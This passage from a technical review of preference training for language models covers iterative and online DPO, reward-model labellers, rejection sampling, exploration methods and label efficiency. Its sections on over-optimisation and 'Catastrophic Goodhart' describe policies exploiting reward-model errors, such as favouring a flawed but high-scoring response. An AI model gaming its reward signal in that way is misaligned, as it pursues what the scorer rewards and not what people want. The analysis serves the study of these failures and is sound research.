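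The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose in each of the three rounds and reached 24.17%. The uncorrected figure was 30.49%, and Xiong and colleagues suspect that UltraRM's bias toward long answers explains the difference. The model surpassed the offline DPO baseline in the second round. But that baseline was the published Zephyr model, which was trained on UltraFeedback's existing responses from ChatGPT and several open models. The two models differed in the sources of their training responses and labels, as well as in the number of rounds.

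Xiong and colleagues later raised the iterative model's score by more than 10 points, to 34.79%, by using a stronger reward model, filtering the prompts heavily and adding new ones written by GPT-4. They did not change the basic algorithm.

In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) published a recipe for applying this approach to Llama-3-8B. They trained a reward model on a broad mixture of open preference datasets and used it to label responses to 60,000 prompts, 20,000 in each of three rounds. For every prompt, they sampled several responses from the current model at two temperatures and paired the best with the worst for training. They ran DPO on all the pairs collected so far, with the original fine-tuned model as the reference and β = 0.1. Starting each round from the previous model's weights, instead of from π0, halved the training time without visible loss of quality.

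| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Chat-Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model | 10.2% | 5.6 |
| Offline DPO | 22.5% | 22.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 31.3% | 29.1 |
| Iterative DPO with a length penalty | 38.1% | 22.1 |
| Iterative DPO with UltraRM-13B as the labeller | 20.7% | 24.3 |

Iterative DPO beat offline DPO by 8.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 6.7 on Chat-Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. Scores on tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge changed little. However, replacing the reward model with UltraRM-13B lowered iterative DPO's AlpacaEval 2 score by 10.6 points, to slightly below the offline baseline.

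Dong and colleagues offer two reasons. UltraRM is weak at judging reasoning, and its scores correlate more strongly with length (0.19, compared with 0.06 for their own model). Training with UltraRM as the labeller led to longer answers even though the training loss was lower, so labels that are easier to learn are not necessarily better. In this recipe, label quality mattered at least as much as collecting the labels in rounds.

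Subtracting a small penalty for each character cut the average answer length from 656 to 382 on the Chat-Arena-Hard prompts. The penalty raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 6.8 points but lowered the Chat-Arena-Hard score by 7, to just below that of offline DPO. Dong and colleagues also found that changing the GPT-4 judge's configuration raised the iterative model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 31.3% to 37.2%.

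Scores from different papers are hard to compare. Dong and colleagues list Llama-3-8B-Instruct at 22.9% on the length-controlled benchmark, but Kim and colleagues measured 32.0% for the same model before any further training. This gap is as large as the gain that Dong and colleagues report from iteration. Only differences within one paper, with the same judge and settings, are worth interpreting. The absolute scores from 2024 are mainly of historical interest.

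If people replaced the reward model, the recipe would also need many more human labels than its 60,000 training pairs. The reward model gives each response a score, but people who label pairs would have to find the best and worst responses to each prompt by comparing them. With eight responses per prompt, this takes at least ten comparisons, even if every judgement is correct, which comes to 600,000 for 60,000 prompts. Dong and colleagues give the number of responses as eight in one place and sixteen in another, and with sixteen the minimum rises to 1.3 million.

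*OffSeeker* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a developer can do without online training. The team built a research agent, a model that searches the web over many steps to answer a question, by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 33,000 recorded searches and then running DPO once on a fixed set of about 21,000 pairs. The agent scored 26.6% on BrowseComp-ZH, a test of difficult web searches in Chinese. WebSailor-32B, which is four times as large and whose training included online reinforcement learning, scored 25.5%.

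These agents differ in their base models and training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of online training. Zhou and colleagues also list WebExplorer-8B, an agent of about the same size that was trained with online reinforcement learning. It beat OffSeeker on three of the six benchmarks and lost on the other three. Comparing the same agent before and after online training is more informative, and the results vary widely. On BrowseComp-ZH, a 30-billion-parameter version of WebSailor improved from 28.3% to 44.1%, while DeepDive-9B fell from 15.7% to 15.1%.

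OffSeeker's DPO data also came from the fine-tuned model itself, a practice that helped Tang and colleagues' offline policies. The model made several attempts at each task, a language model scored them, and Zhou and colleagues paired the two best with the two worst. One round of DPO on those pairs raised the BrowseComp-ZH score from 24.2% to 26.6%. Zhou and colleagues did not run a second round, so the experiment cannot show whether one would have helped.

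Zhou and colleagues found that 50 training steps of online reinforcement learning cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. A method that needs fewer labels can still be more expensive if every new response requires paid searches.

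## When a fixed reward model supplies the labels

In much of what papers call online training, the developer trains a reward model once and uses it to score the responses from every later round, as Dong and colleagues did in their Llama-3 recipe. These scores add no new information about what people prefer. A ready-made reward model trained on someone else's data does add outside judgements, but only once.

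In the idealised theory, if the first round ends at the exact Gibbs policy for the fitted reward and π0 stays the reference, later rounds change nothing. Iterating can help only if the first round doesn't reach that policy, or if a policy fitted directly to the labels is worse than the one the reward model implies, and there is evidence for both.

### Reaching the target in several steps

Rejection sampling is a way to draw from the Gibbs policy without training toward it first. The developer samples a response y from π0 and keeps it with probability

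exp(−(R − r(y))/β),

where R is the highest reward any response to that prompt could get. The responses that survive follow the Gibbs policy exactly, and the developer can run DPO on pairs of them. The difficulty is how few survive. Xiong and colleagues consider a typical response whose reward is 1 below the best. At β = 0.1, the acceptance rate is exp(−10), or about 0.00004, so one pair takes about 44,000 samples.

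That figure is close to a worst case. In the earlier two-response example, π0 gives the good response 1% of the time, and the acceptance rate at β = 0.1 is also about 1%, because the good response is always accepted. The rate falls to 0.00004 only when responses with near-maximum reward are much rarer than 1%. In practice, developers fix the number of candidates in advance. If too few of them are good, the pairs they keep do not represent the target, and Xiong and colleagues warn that training on those pairs can be worse than ordinary DPO.

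The paper's multi-step method approaches the target through a series of Gibbs policies with decreasing KL coefficients, all relative to π0. Each step samples from the previous policy, so it needs to correct only part of the difference. In the example, the acceptance rate at each step is exp(−10/11), about 40%, with eleven equal steps in 1/β, and 3.6% with three.

The saving comes from having a model at each stage that can write new responses close to the intermediate target. Filtering the same pool of responses eleven times would save nothing, since keeping 40% each time still leaves 0.00004 of the pool. The reward function and the reference stay the same, and only the sampler changes. Kim and colleagues describe the same coverage improvement, but here it comes from computation instead of new labels.

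In the 3B experiment, multi-step rejection sampling beat offline DPO by 0.44 points of gold reward without any new gold labels, about 85% of the hybrid's 0.52-point lead. On the UltraFeedback prompts, it led by 0.70 points, compared with the hybrid's 0.75. Longer answers do not explain the improvement, since their average length was 240, almost the same as offline DPO's 241.

We should therefore attribute less of the hybrid's success to fresh labels. The hybrid collected two thirds of its gold labels later, but gained only 0.08 over an offline learner that made good use of the same number. The hybrid might have gained more if it had also trained a reward model and used it between rounds, but Xiong and colleagues did not test that combination.

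The outside check by GPT-4 is too small to settle the matter. On 100 HH-RLHF prompts, the multi-step model won 37 comparisons with offline DPO, lost 24 and tied 39, a win rate of 56.5% with a standard error of nearly 4 points. The hybrid's win rate was 65%, but the difference between the two models could be due to chance. On UltraFeedback prompts, the multi-step model's win rate was 60.5%. The hybrid's win rate is 59% in one table, but the wins and losses in another come to 52% and are identical to those of single-step rejection sampling, so one of the entries is probably a mistake.

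Most of the gain in gold score over offline DPO seems to come from moving the sampler gradually. Single-step rejection sampling, which also uses a learned reward, gained only 0.10, leaving the other 0.34 to the gradual movement. This split is rough because the experiment did not equalise computation.

### Why rewards can be easier to learn than policies

Xiong and colleagues suspect that the reward model generalises better than the policy because reward functions are simpler. Swamy and colleagues (2025) develop the same explanation in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. It seems at first to conflict with the algebra behind DPO, in which every reward function corresponds to a Gibbs policy. If the reward and policy classes match exactly, neither is simpler, and the same labels lead to the same policy whether one fits a reward model first or fits the policy directly. The theorems with linear rewards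 and log-linear policies therefore cannot show any advantage for the reward model.

Neural networks write one token at a time, and this breaks the symmetry. Let V(s) be the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways π0 could complete a partial response s. The Gibbs policy gives the next token a with probability

π⋆(a|s) = π0(a|s) V(s followed by a)/V(s).

A reward model only has to score finished responses, but the policy has to predict how every partial response is likely to turn out. Suppose people want summaries of exactly twenty words. Counting the words in a finished summary is easy, but a writer who ignores the limit until word nineteen will usually miss it. With a reward model, the developer can learn V from as many sampled completions as the budget allows, without more human feedback.

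A simpler reward model can also average out noise in the labels. Suppose people compare one pair of answers for each of 1,000 prompts, and in every pair one answer cites a source, which raises its reward by 1. About 270 labels will favour the answer without the citation. A reward model with a single weight for citations estimates the reward gap with a standard error of 0.07, so it ranks all the pairs correctly. A policy flexible enough to treat each prompt separately learns the wrong preference on those 270 prompts. Relabelling the pairs with the reward model would correct these errors without any new human labels. Relabelling would help less if the policy generalised across prompts as well as the reward model does.

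Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) provide a fairly direct test in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*. They trained models with 125 million and 500 million parameters on human comparisons and measured how often each model picked the answer that people preferred in other pairs. Models trained as reward models, which output a single number, were right 64.8% of the time on average. Models trained with DPO were right 53.8% of the time, or 54.9% with supervised fine-tuning first.

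However, the size of the gap is suspicious. The main text describes ranking answers by their probability under the trained policy, while an appendix uses the ratio of that probability to the reference model's, which is what DPO fits. An answer's probability falls with every extra word, so a test based on probability alone would favour short answers and understate what the policy had learned.

Afzali and colleagues then used such small models to relabel recorded pairs for stronger models. They evaluated a trained model by how often a separate reward model rated its answer above the fine-tuned starting model's. On HH-RLHF, they averaged the results over four model sizes in each of two families, OPT and Qwen.

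| Labels for the strong model | OPT | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 59.9% | 67.3% |
| Small model trained with DPO | 61.2% | 68.1% |
| Small reward model, weighted by confidence | 64.8% | 73.1% |

In the last row, each pair is weighted in proportion to 2σ(z) − 1, where z is the gap between the two scores, so pairs with similar scores have almost no influence. The improvement of about five points is consistent with the idea that a reward model can clean up noisy labels. But the middle row is hard to believe. In the same paper's accuracy test, those annotators agreed with people only about 52% of the time on this dataset, and labels barely better than chance should not produce results as good as human labels do. Either the accuracy test was misleading or the final score depends only weakly on the labels. The starting models also differed, because each was fine-tuned on the preferred answers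 from its own set of labels.

### Learning from reward differences

A reward model can give more than the name of a winner. In reward distillation, the developer fits the policy to the difference between two scores by minimising the average of

[β log(π(y1)/π0(y1)) − β log(π(y2)/π0(y2)) − (r̂(y1) − r̂(y2))]².

Estimating a reward gap of 1 with a standard error of 0.1 from Bradley-Terry labels takes about 510 comparisons of the same pair, while the reward model returns its gap in one query. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* proves that on-policy distillation converges faster than DPO for this reason.

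Reward differences also preserve information that is lost when a fixed model only picks a winner. People would split almost evenly between the two responses with rewards of 0.50 and 0.51. A reward model that always picks the higher scorer would never choose the first, and DPO run to convergence on those labels would almost eliminate it. Distillation at β = 0.1 gives the second response 52.5% of the time, matching the Gibbs policy.

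However, the faster rate applies to matching the reward model, not human preferences. If the reward model's gap is 1.5 and the true gap is 1, distillation learns 1.5. In the AlpacaEval 2 experiment by Kim and colleagues, both distillation methods finished slightly behind DPO with new responses in every round, so label noise was probably not the main obstacle there.

### How a small reward error grows

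Gao, Schulman and Hilton described over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), with the gold-reward design that Xiong and colleagues later used. As the policy moves away from its starting point, the gold reward rises and then falls.

Suppose π0 gives a flawed response once in 10,000 answers. The flawed response has a true reward of 0, but the reward model scores it 1, perhaps because it is long and confident. All other responses have a true and estimated reward of 0.5. A dataset of 1,000 pairs from π0 has about an 18% chance of containing the flawed response, so the error could easily go unnoticed. The table shows what happens at β = 0.1 if each round finds the exact Gibbs policy and then uses it as the next reference.

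| Round | Share of flawed responses | Estimated reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.01% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.5% | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 69% | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 99.7% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

After one round, the damage would be hard to detect in a test of ordinary size. Two rounds later, the policy is useless, even though the estimated reward has risen in every round. If π0 remains the reference, the share stays at 1.5% no matter how many rounds the developer runs, but a single round at β = 0.033 would cause the same collapse.

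The policy can keep improving despite errors in the reward model. If true rewards and errors are independent under π0, and both follow normal distributions with the same spread, half of every increase in estimated reward is real, however small β is. Whether errors reverse the gains depends on the rare responses with the largest errors.

### Why a KL penalty does not prevent it

Kwa and colleagues (2024) argue in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty fails if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t.

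Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t² for responses from π0. Errors above a million then occur once in 10^12 responses. Consider a policy that behaves exactly like π0 99.9% of the time and picks one of these responses the other 0.1%. Its estimated reward rises by at least 1,000, but its KL divergence from π0 is only 0.02. Even at β = 1,000, the penalty is just 20, so the policy scores far higher than π0 on the regularised objective.

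The penalty grows only with the logarithm of how rare the chosen responses are, while the error grows as a power of their rarity. A larger β doesn't solve this, because there are always still rarer responses with still larger errors. The sum Z is therefore infinite, and the Gibbs policy does not exist. At an ordinary β, the penalty is also too small to keep the policy from choosing such responses more than 0.1% of the time. Choosing them every time raises the KL divergence to 27.6, which at β = 0.1 adds a penalty of only 2.8, while the reward rises by a million. If the errors are unrelated to true quality, the answers are then no better than π0's average.

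The penalty works when the errors have thin tails. If they follow a standard normal distribution, a response that occurs once in 10^12 samples has an error of about 7, so the same KL divergence allows an increase of about 7 instead of a million.

A real reward model gives finite scores to a finite number of possible responses, so its errors cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, but they can behave that way over the range that training reaches. Clipping the scores guarantees that the Gibbs policy exists, but not that it is good. In the example with the flawed response, all the rewards were between 0 and 1, yet at β = 0.05 the policy produced that response 69% of the time.

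### Two cases in which online DPO did worse

Two papers from 2026 report that DPO with a fixed labeller did worse online than offline. The failure is clearer in an additional experiment by Afzali and colleagues with Qwen2.5-3B, in which a small annotator labelled new responses from the model being trained. The same annotator had helped with recorded pairs.

| Training and labeller | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
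|---|---|---|
| Offline, small annotator with confidence weights | 61.3% | 56.6% |
| Online, small annotator with confidence weights | 55.1% | 46.2% |
| Online, small annotator without weights | 56.3% | 44.1% |
| Online, separate reward model | 85.3% | 66.9% |

A score of 46.2% means that, according to the evaluator, training made the summaries worse than the starting model's. Weighting by confidence did not solve the problem, because an annotator can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar text.

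The same online procedure had the best results when a separate reward model supplied the labels, so online training itself was not at fault. That model also has about half a billion parameters, which means size does not explain the difference. However, it learned from other data, so the last row reflects the effect of a better labeller as well as online training.

Afzali and colleagues attribute this result to a change in the responses. The annotator was trained only on recorded pairs, and a plot of the text representations shows the new responses in a different region from the recorded ones. This explanation is plausible, but they did not measure the annotator's accuracy on the new responses. The offline scores are also uncertain, because they are identical to those the paper gives elsewhere for OPT-13B, and another of its tables lists 73.3% and 62.7% for Qwen2.5-3B. Offline training does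 better with either set of numbers.

In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) trained language models on their own responses in several languages, using scores from a reward model trained only on English preferences. For each prompt, they sampled 64 responses and paired the best with one scoring about two standard deviations below the average. On seven Danish tests, offline DPO improved EuroLLM-9B by about 0.6 points, while online DPO with the same reward model stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model.

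Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop that amplifies the reward model's biases. But over-optimisation should eventually push quality below its starting point, and here quality hardly changed. The result would be the same if training had barely changed the policy. The online version also sampled only 16 responses per prompt. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 64 is about 2.3 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 16 is only about 1.8 above, so the online version probably had smaller score differences to learn from.

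The offline data in this experiment came from the starting model, so the comparison shows only what later sampling adds. When the researchers used another model's responses instead, offline DPO generally produced smaller gains. They trained small adapter matrices (LoRA) instead of all the weights and tried one online method in one language. They call the result "suggestive rather than a general claim".

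These failures are consistent with the success of multi-step rejection sampling. In that experiment, the recorded responses came from a model closely related to the policy, so a reward model fitted to them was likely to score the new ones correctly. The reward model that supplied labels in the Qwen experiment was trained on conversations written by other models. Before reusing a reward model for another round, a developer could have people label a few hundred of the latest responses to check whether its accuracy has dropped.

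### What refreshing the reward model changes

If people label new responses and the developer refits the reward model, over-optimisation can expose the errors that caused it. In the example with the flawed response, 1,000 pairs from π0 would include an average of about 0.2 comparisons between the flawed response and an ordinary one. After the first round, 1,000 pairs from the new policy include about 29. Human labels for those 29 pairs estimate the reward gap with a standard error of 0.38. The reward model's error in the gap is 1.0, so the labels will usually reveal it. A fixed reward model would choose the flawed response in all 29 pairs and reinforce the mistake.

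Waiting too long makes the correction harder. After the third round in the table, the policy gives the flawed response 99.7% of the time, and only about six pairs in 1,000 compare it with anything else. The developer would do better to refit the reward model while the policy still gives a mixture of responses, and to keep the old comparisons in the training data so that the new fit still reflects them.

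Refreshing the reward model helps more when the old one is less accurate on the new responses. In the 3B experiment, new gold labels added only 0.08 to the result of multi-step rejection sampling. The annotator in the Qwen experiment was unreliable, so there was much more to correct. Afzali and colleagues suggest updating the annotator continuously as the policy changes, but leave this to future work. Xiong and colleagues prefer human feedback to a learned reward. They accept that a learned reward's labels can be useful, since human labels are noisy too, but expect human judgement to remain reliable much further from the starting model.

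Refreshing the reward model corrects overestimates more easily than underestimates. Suppose π0 gives an excellent response once in 10,000 answers, and the reward model scores it 0.2, while ordinary responses get 0.5. At β = 0.1, training makes the excellent response about twenty times rarer, or one in 200,000. People will almost never see it in the next batch, so the refitted reward model is likely to keep underrating it unless the developer looks for responses that the reward model may have misjudged.

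## Experiments on deliberate exploration

A fair test of deliberate exploration needs two learners that sample from the current policy and receive the same number of labels, where only one deliberately selects uncertain responses. Otherwise, we can't tell whether exploration reduces the number of labels needed beyond what on-policy sampling already achieves.

The most detailed test comes from Google DeepMind. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues trained a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 simulated comparisons. Some of them had earlier worked on *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), which used uncertainty to improve a reward model but left the language model unchanged.

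In the new experiment, π0 is Gemma after supervised fine-tuning. The labeller is a reward model that DeepMind built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. For each pair of responses, it computes the Bradley-Terry probability that the first wins, and the first is labelled the winner with that probability. The labels are noisy, like human ones, but all come from a single reward function. Training uses each of the 200,000 prompts once, in batches of 64. The trained model's score is the average probability, under the same labeller, that its answer beats π0's on 1,000 other prompts.

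| Procedure | Responses for labelling | When the models change |
|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | Two from π0 | After all the labels are in |
| Periodic RLHF | Two from the latest policy | Every 400 batches, retraining from the initial weights |
| Online RLHF | Two random responses out of 16 from the current policy | After every batch |
| Information-directed exploration | The most informative two out of 16 from the current policy | After every batch |

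Periodic RLHF produces its first new policy after 25,600 labels. Until then, it uses the same data as offline RLHF, so results at 20,000 labels provide no evidence about training in a few large rounds.

### Finding pairs that the reward model is unsure about

In information-directed exploration, the reward model has a main output layer (a "head") and 100 additional ones. Each additional head adds the outputs of two small networks, one random and never trained, the other trained on the labels. The trained networks learn to compensate for the random ones on familiar pairs, so the heads give similar outputs there, but the random networks still make the outputs differ on unfamiliar pairs. The heads share the language model's other layers, so they add less than 5% more parameters.

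Sixteen responses form 120 pairs. Each additional head predicts how likely the first response in a pair is to win, and the learner requests a label for the pair whose predictions have the largest variance. If every head predicts 50%, the variance is zero, and the learner would gain nothing from the label because the labeller's choice would be random. If half the heads predict 30% and half predict 70%, the variance is 0.04, and the label helps show which half is right. For a question about the sentiment of a comment, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

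This rule differs from the uncertainty width in the proofs, which measures uncertainty about the reward gap but not how much a label would reduce it. If half the heads estimate a gap of 4 and half a gap of 6, they disagree about the reward as much as heads that estimate −1 and 1. But the first group predicts win rates of 98% and nearly 100%, while the second predicts 27% and 73%, so the variance of the predicted win rates is almost 900 times as large in the second group. The rule therefore avoids the one-sided comparisons that lead to the factor 1/c² in the theory.

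No theorem guarantees that the true reward lies within the range of the heads' estimates. The heads also share most of the network, so they may all miss the same feature of a response. In addition, the learner can choose only among the 16 responses that the policy samples. An excellent response that the policy gives once in 1,000 answers appears in only about 1.6% of these sets. The enhancer in the proofs could make such a response more likely.

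### The affirmative nudge and the moving anchor

The policy learns from the reward model's estimates. Let p be the estimated probability that y beats y′. For each pair, the policy moves in the direction

(p − ½ + ε) ∇ log π(y|x),

minus the gradient of a KL penalty, where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's weights. The learner then repeats the step with the two responses swapped. The small positive constant ε is the "affirmative nudge". Without it, online training improved the policy for a while before its win rate collapsed. Asghari and colleagues could avoid the collapse by stopping early or lowering the learning rate, but both gave worse results than the nudge.

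If p = 0.7 and ε = 0, the two responses have weights of 0.2 and −0.2, and both can become less likely, as with DPO. With ε = 0.05, the weights are 0.25 and −0.15, which counteracts this drop in likelihood.

In standard policy-gradient theory, adding a constant to every weight makes no difference on average if the responses come from the policy itself. But here the learner samples each token from only the five most likely ones, so the nudge shifts probability toward those tokens and away from tokens the learner never samples. This may be why the nudge prevents the collapse, but the experiments do not test this explanation.

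The KL penalty also differs from the one in J. It keeps the policy close to an "anchor", a moving average of the policy's recent weights, rather than to π0. Like a penalty with a reference that moves every round, it limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it can eventually go. It also measures the divergence in the opposite direction, as KL(anchor‖π). The theorems that assume a fixed reference therefore do not apply to this algorithm, and the experiment does not measure the shortfall in J. The offline baseline uses the same kind of anchor.

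### How much of the saving comes from exploration

Information-directed exploration with fewer than 20,000 labels matched the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues say that earlier work, on a narrower range of prompts, cut the number of labels needed by a factor of two to five.

In the win-rate curves, the gap between offline and online RLHF shows the effect of updating the models continuously, and the further gap between online RLHF and information-directed exploration shows the effect of choosing the pairs. Asghari and colleagues describe both gains as enormous, but they give a figure only for the two combined, so the tenfold saving doesn't measure what exploration adds to on-policy sampling.

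Comparing online RLHF with information-directed exploration is a fairly clean test of exploration, because both learners draw 16 responses from the current policy for each prompt and receive one label. The exploring learner also has a larger main head, but a larger head did not improve the other procedures.

The gap between offline and online RLHF is harder to interpret. The online learner uses the nudge and trains on the responses that its reward model ranks highest and lowest, including responses to extra prompts without labels. The offline policy trains on random pairs without the nudge. In the 3B experiment by Xiong and colleagues, making better use of a learned reward produced most of the hybrid's improvement without new labels. A stronger offline method might likewise need fewer than 200,000 labels here, although the team tuned each procedure separately.

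The online procedures use fewer labels, probably without generating more text overall. They generate 32 responses per label, or 640,000 for 20,000 labels. If offline RLHF also uses batches of 64 for its policy updates, it generates about four responses per label, or 800,000 for 200,000 labels.

The separate reward model seems to matter a lot. When the team updated the policy directly from the labels, as in DPO, the best online result beat offline RLHF but was well below online RLHF with a reward model, so we should not expect the same saving from exploration methods that only modify DPO.

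The paper's larger claim, a 1,000-fold saving, is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fit the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b)

to the win rates of offline RLHF and information-directed exploration, where n is the number of labels and a and b are fitted constants. The curves predict that one million labels with exploration would match one billion without it. The offline data end at 200,000 labels, so this prediction goes 5,000 times beyond them.

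For the saving to grow from 10-fold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at a million, b must be about 2.2 times as large with exploration as without it. If b were 1.5 times as large, the saving at a million labels would be about 70-fold, and if b were the same in both cases, the saving would stay at 10-fold. The formula also assumes that both win rates eventually approach 100%.

### Exploration bonuses in the DPO loss

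Tests of XPO and similar methods compare models after a fixed number of rounds, so they measure how much a bonus improves the model but not how many labels it saves. Xie and colleagues tested XPO with the Llama-3-8B recipe from *RLHF Workflow*, using two responses per prompt and a preference model as the labeller. After three rounds, XPO scored 29.4% on the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, compared with 27.3% for iterative DPO with the same number of labels. On Arena-Hard, it led by 2.3 points. Xie and colleagues warn that different random seeds can change win rates by 3 to 4 points, so neither difference is convincing on its own.

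*Exploratory Preference Optimization* presents XPO as saving data because it performs comparably to the final model of Dong and colleagues, who generated four times as many responses. But iterative DPO without the exploration bonus used as few responses as XPO, and both methods beat that model on Arena-Hard and scored lower than it on AlpacaEval 2. Most of the apparent saving therefore does not come from exploration.

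In *Self-Exploring Language Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested a similar bonus, called SELM. They split the 61,000 prompts of UltraFeedback into three rounds and used PairRM, a 0.4-billion-parameter ranking model, as the labeller. For each prompt, PairRM ranked one new response against two recorded ones. The baseline was iterative DPO, whose settings they had tuned extensively.

SELM raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score of Zephyr-7B-SFT by 16.2 points and iterative DPO raised it by 14.2, so the bonus accounts for about two points. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SELM ended 1.5 points above the final round of iterative DPO, but only 0.8 above its best round. These scores are averages over three runs. In direct comparisons on Zephyr, SELM also beat iterative DPO trained on twice as much data, which is the closest this experiment comes to measuring how many labels the bonus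 saves.

XPO and SELM do not estimate uncertainty, so their bonuses do not depend on which comparisons people have already made. In the proof for XPO, the strength of the bonus depends on the coverability of the policy class. Nobody can compute this for a language model, so developers have to tune the strength. SELM also replaces the reference policy with the latest policy after each round, which the algorithm in its proof does not do.

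Tuning can make a useless bonus look effective. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) compares several bonuses within the same iterative DPO procedure and reports its main results at the best of five strengths, from 1 to 10^−8. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of five runs will score 1.2 points higher than a single run on average, even if the bonus has no effect.

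DEPO, the May 2026 method with a data-dependent bonus, estimates uncertainty from past comparisons. Zhang and colleagues tested it on Llama-3-8B over three rounds, using a reward model as the labeller. POPO is the practical version of SE-POPO.

| Method after three rounds | AlpacaEval 2 | Win rate judged by the labeller, prompts similar to training |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 36.1% | 72.5% |
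| XPO | 38.2% | 72.9% |
| POPO | 40.1% | 73.2% |
| DEPO | 41.6% | 74.1% |

XPO led by 2.1 points on AlpacaEval 2, close to the gain in its original test, which makes a small improvement more believable. But when the labeller judged the results, XPO led by only 0.4 points and DEPO by 1.6. The theory is about learning the labeller's preferences more efficiently, so it does not explain why the gains were larger with a different judge.

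It is also unclear how much DEPO's uncertainty estimate contributes. The proof multiplies the width by a confidence factor, so the bonus shrinks as labels accumulate. In practice, Zhang and colleagues divide the width by its median over past pairs and multiply the result by 0.02. The typical bonus therefore stays at about 0.02 no matter how many labels have been collected.

This number is too small to affect training much. DEPO adds it, as b, to the input z of a logistic function, which changes the function's slope by a factor between exp(−b) and exp(b). For a typical pair, the uncertainty estimate therefore changes the bonus's effect on the gradient by at most about 2%. Zhang and colleagues tested three values of the multiplier, but not zero, so the results do not show whether DEPO would do worse without the estimate.

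Their test of samplers is more informative. The average reward after three rounds was 0.21 when both responses came from the current policy and −2.63 when one came from the previous policy and the other from π0. This supports Chen and colleagues' objection that π0 is too weak an opponent, although the learner's own sampling policy also differed between the two runs.

### Choosing what to label

In *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured label savings more directly. They compared ordinary online DPO with XPO, active preference learning (APL) and their own method, SEA, on TL;DR summaries. The policies had 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and a simulated "preference oracle" supplied the labels and judged the results. SEA needed the fewest labels to reach each win rate they examined.

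SEA uses Thompson sampling, which randomly draws a reward function from those that are plausible given the labels and looks for the best response under it. The method therefore rarely selects a response whose reward is uncertain but almost certainly low. Exact Thompson sampling is intractable for language models, so SEA approximates the uncertainty about rewards and uses the current policy to guide the search for responses.

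Liu and colleagues also report that pure exploration, which collects labels only for the most uncertain preferences, is not the best strategy even when the developer's only goal is to use few labels. Information-directed exploration applies a similar rule to only 16 responses from the current policy, which may exclude most responses that are too poor to be worth comparing.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, April 2026) found much less benefit from active selection. It compared APL with random selection of pairs from the current policy by training four models of up to seven billion parameters, with 10,000 examples per setting and either reward models or versions of GPT-5 as labellers. APL did not consistently improve win rate over random selection, and each cycle of labelling and training took about 20 times as long.

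This does not contradict DeepMind's result, because APL's rule is very different. It first picks the prompts for which the policy's answers vary most, then the pairs with the largest gap in implied reward. A large gap means the implied reward strongly favors one response. If the gap is 5 and the estimate is right, the label will match the prediction 99.3% of the time. The rule can find confident mistakes, but it does not select for pairs that plausible reward functions would rank differently. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one selection rule.

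APL helped prevent collapse in one case. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness with a safety reward model as the labeller, random selection lowered accuracy on general benchmarks by an average of 9.6 points (standard deviation 15.9 across runs). With APL, accuracy hardly changed. The effect was much smaller for the stronger models.

| Test | Policy size | Source of new labels | Comparison | Result |
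|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asghari and colleagues | 9B | Gemini 1.5 Pro reward model | Offline RLHF | One tenth of the labels, including the effect of online updating |
| Liu and colleagues, SEA | 1B to 6.9B | Preference oracle | Online DPO, XPO and APL | Fewest labels for each win rate |
| Xie and colleagues, XPO | 8B | Preference model | Iterative DPO | 2.0 points on AlpacaEval 2 |
| Zhang and colleagues, SELM | 7B and 8B | PairRM | Iterative DPO | 2.1 and 1.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 |
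| Zhang and colleagues, DEPO | 8B | Reward model | Iterative DPO | 5.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 |
| Oh and colleagues, APL | 1.7B to 7B | Reward models and GPT-5 | Random on-policy pairs | No consistent gain |

None of these tests used new human labels. DeepMind's labeller had been trained on human feedback. In an additional test of DEPO on programming problems, programs were compared using test cases. DEPO solved 62.5% of the easy problems and iterative DPO solved 57.6%, but on hard problems the difference was only one percentage point.

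A simulated labeller judges every pair equally quickly, but people may need longer for the pairs that an exploring learner selects. In one of DeepMind's examples, the most informative pair was two answers to a reading-comprehension question that reached the same conclusion by different reasoning, while the least informative was two nearly identical sentences. If people took three times as long over informative pairs, needing a tenth as many labels would reduce their working time by only 70%.

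## What developers report from their own training pipelines

Developers who release language models have collected the new human labels that most of these experiments only simulate. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic retrained an early assistant about once a week on crowdworkers' comparisons. Meta used human annotators in several rounds of training, described in *Llama 2* (2023) and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). For *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) used GPT-4o instead of human annotators and ran only one round of preference training.

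| | Bai and colleagues | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | Roughly weekly for about five weeks | Five versions, with new labels every week | Six | One |
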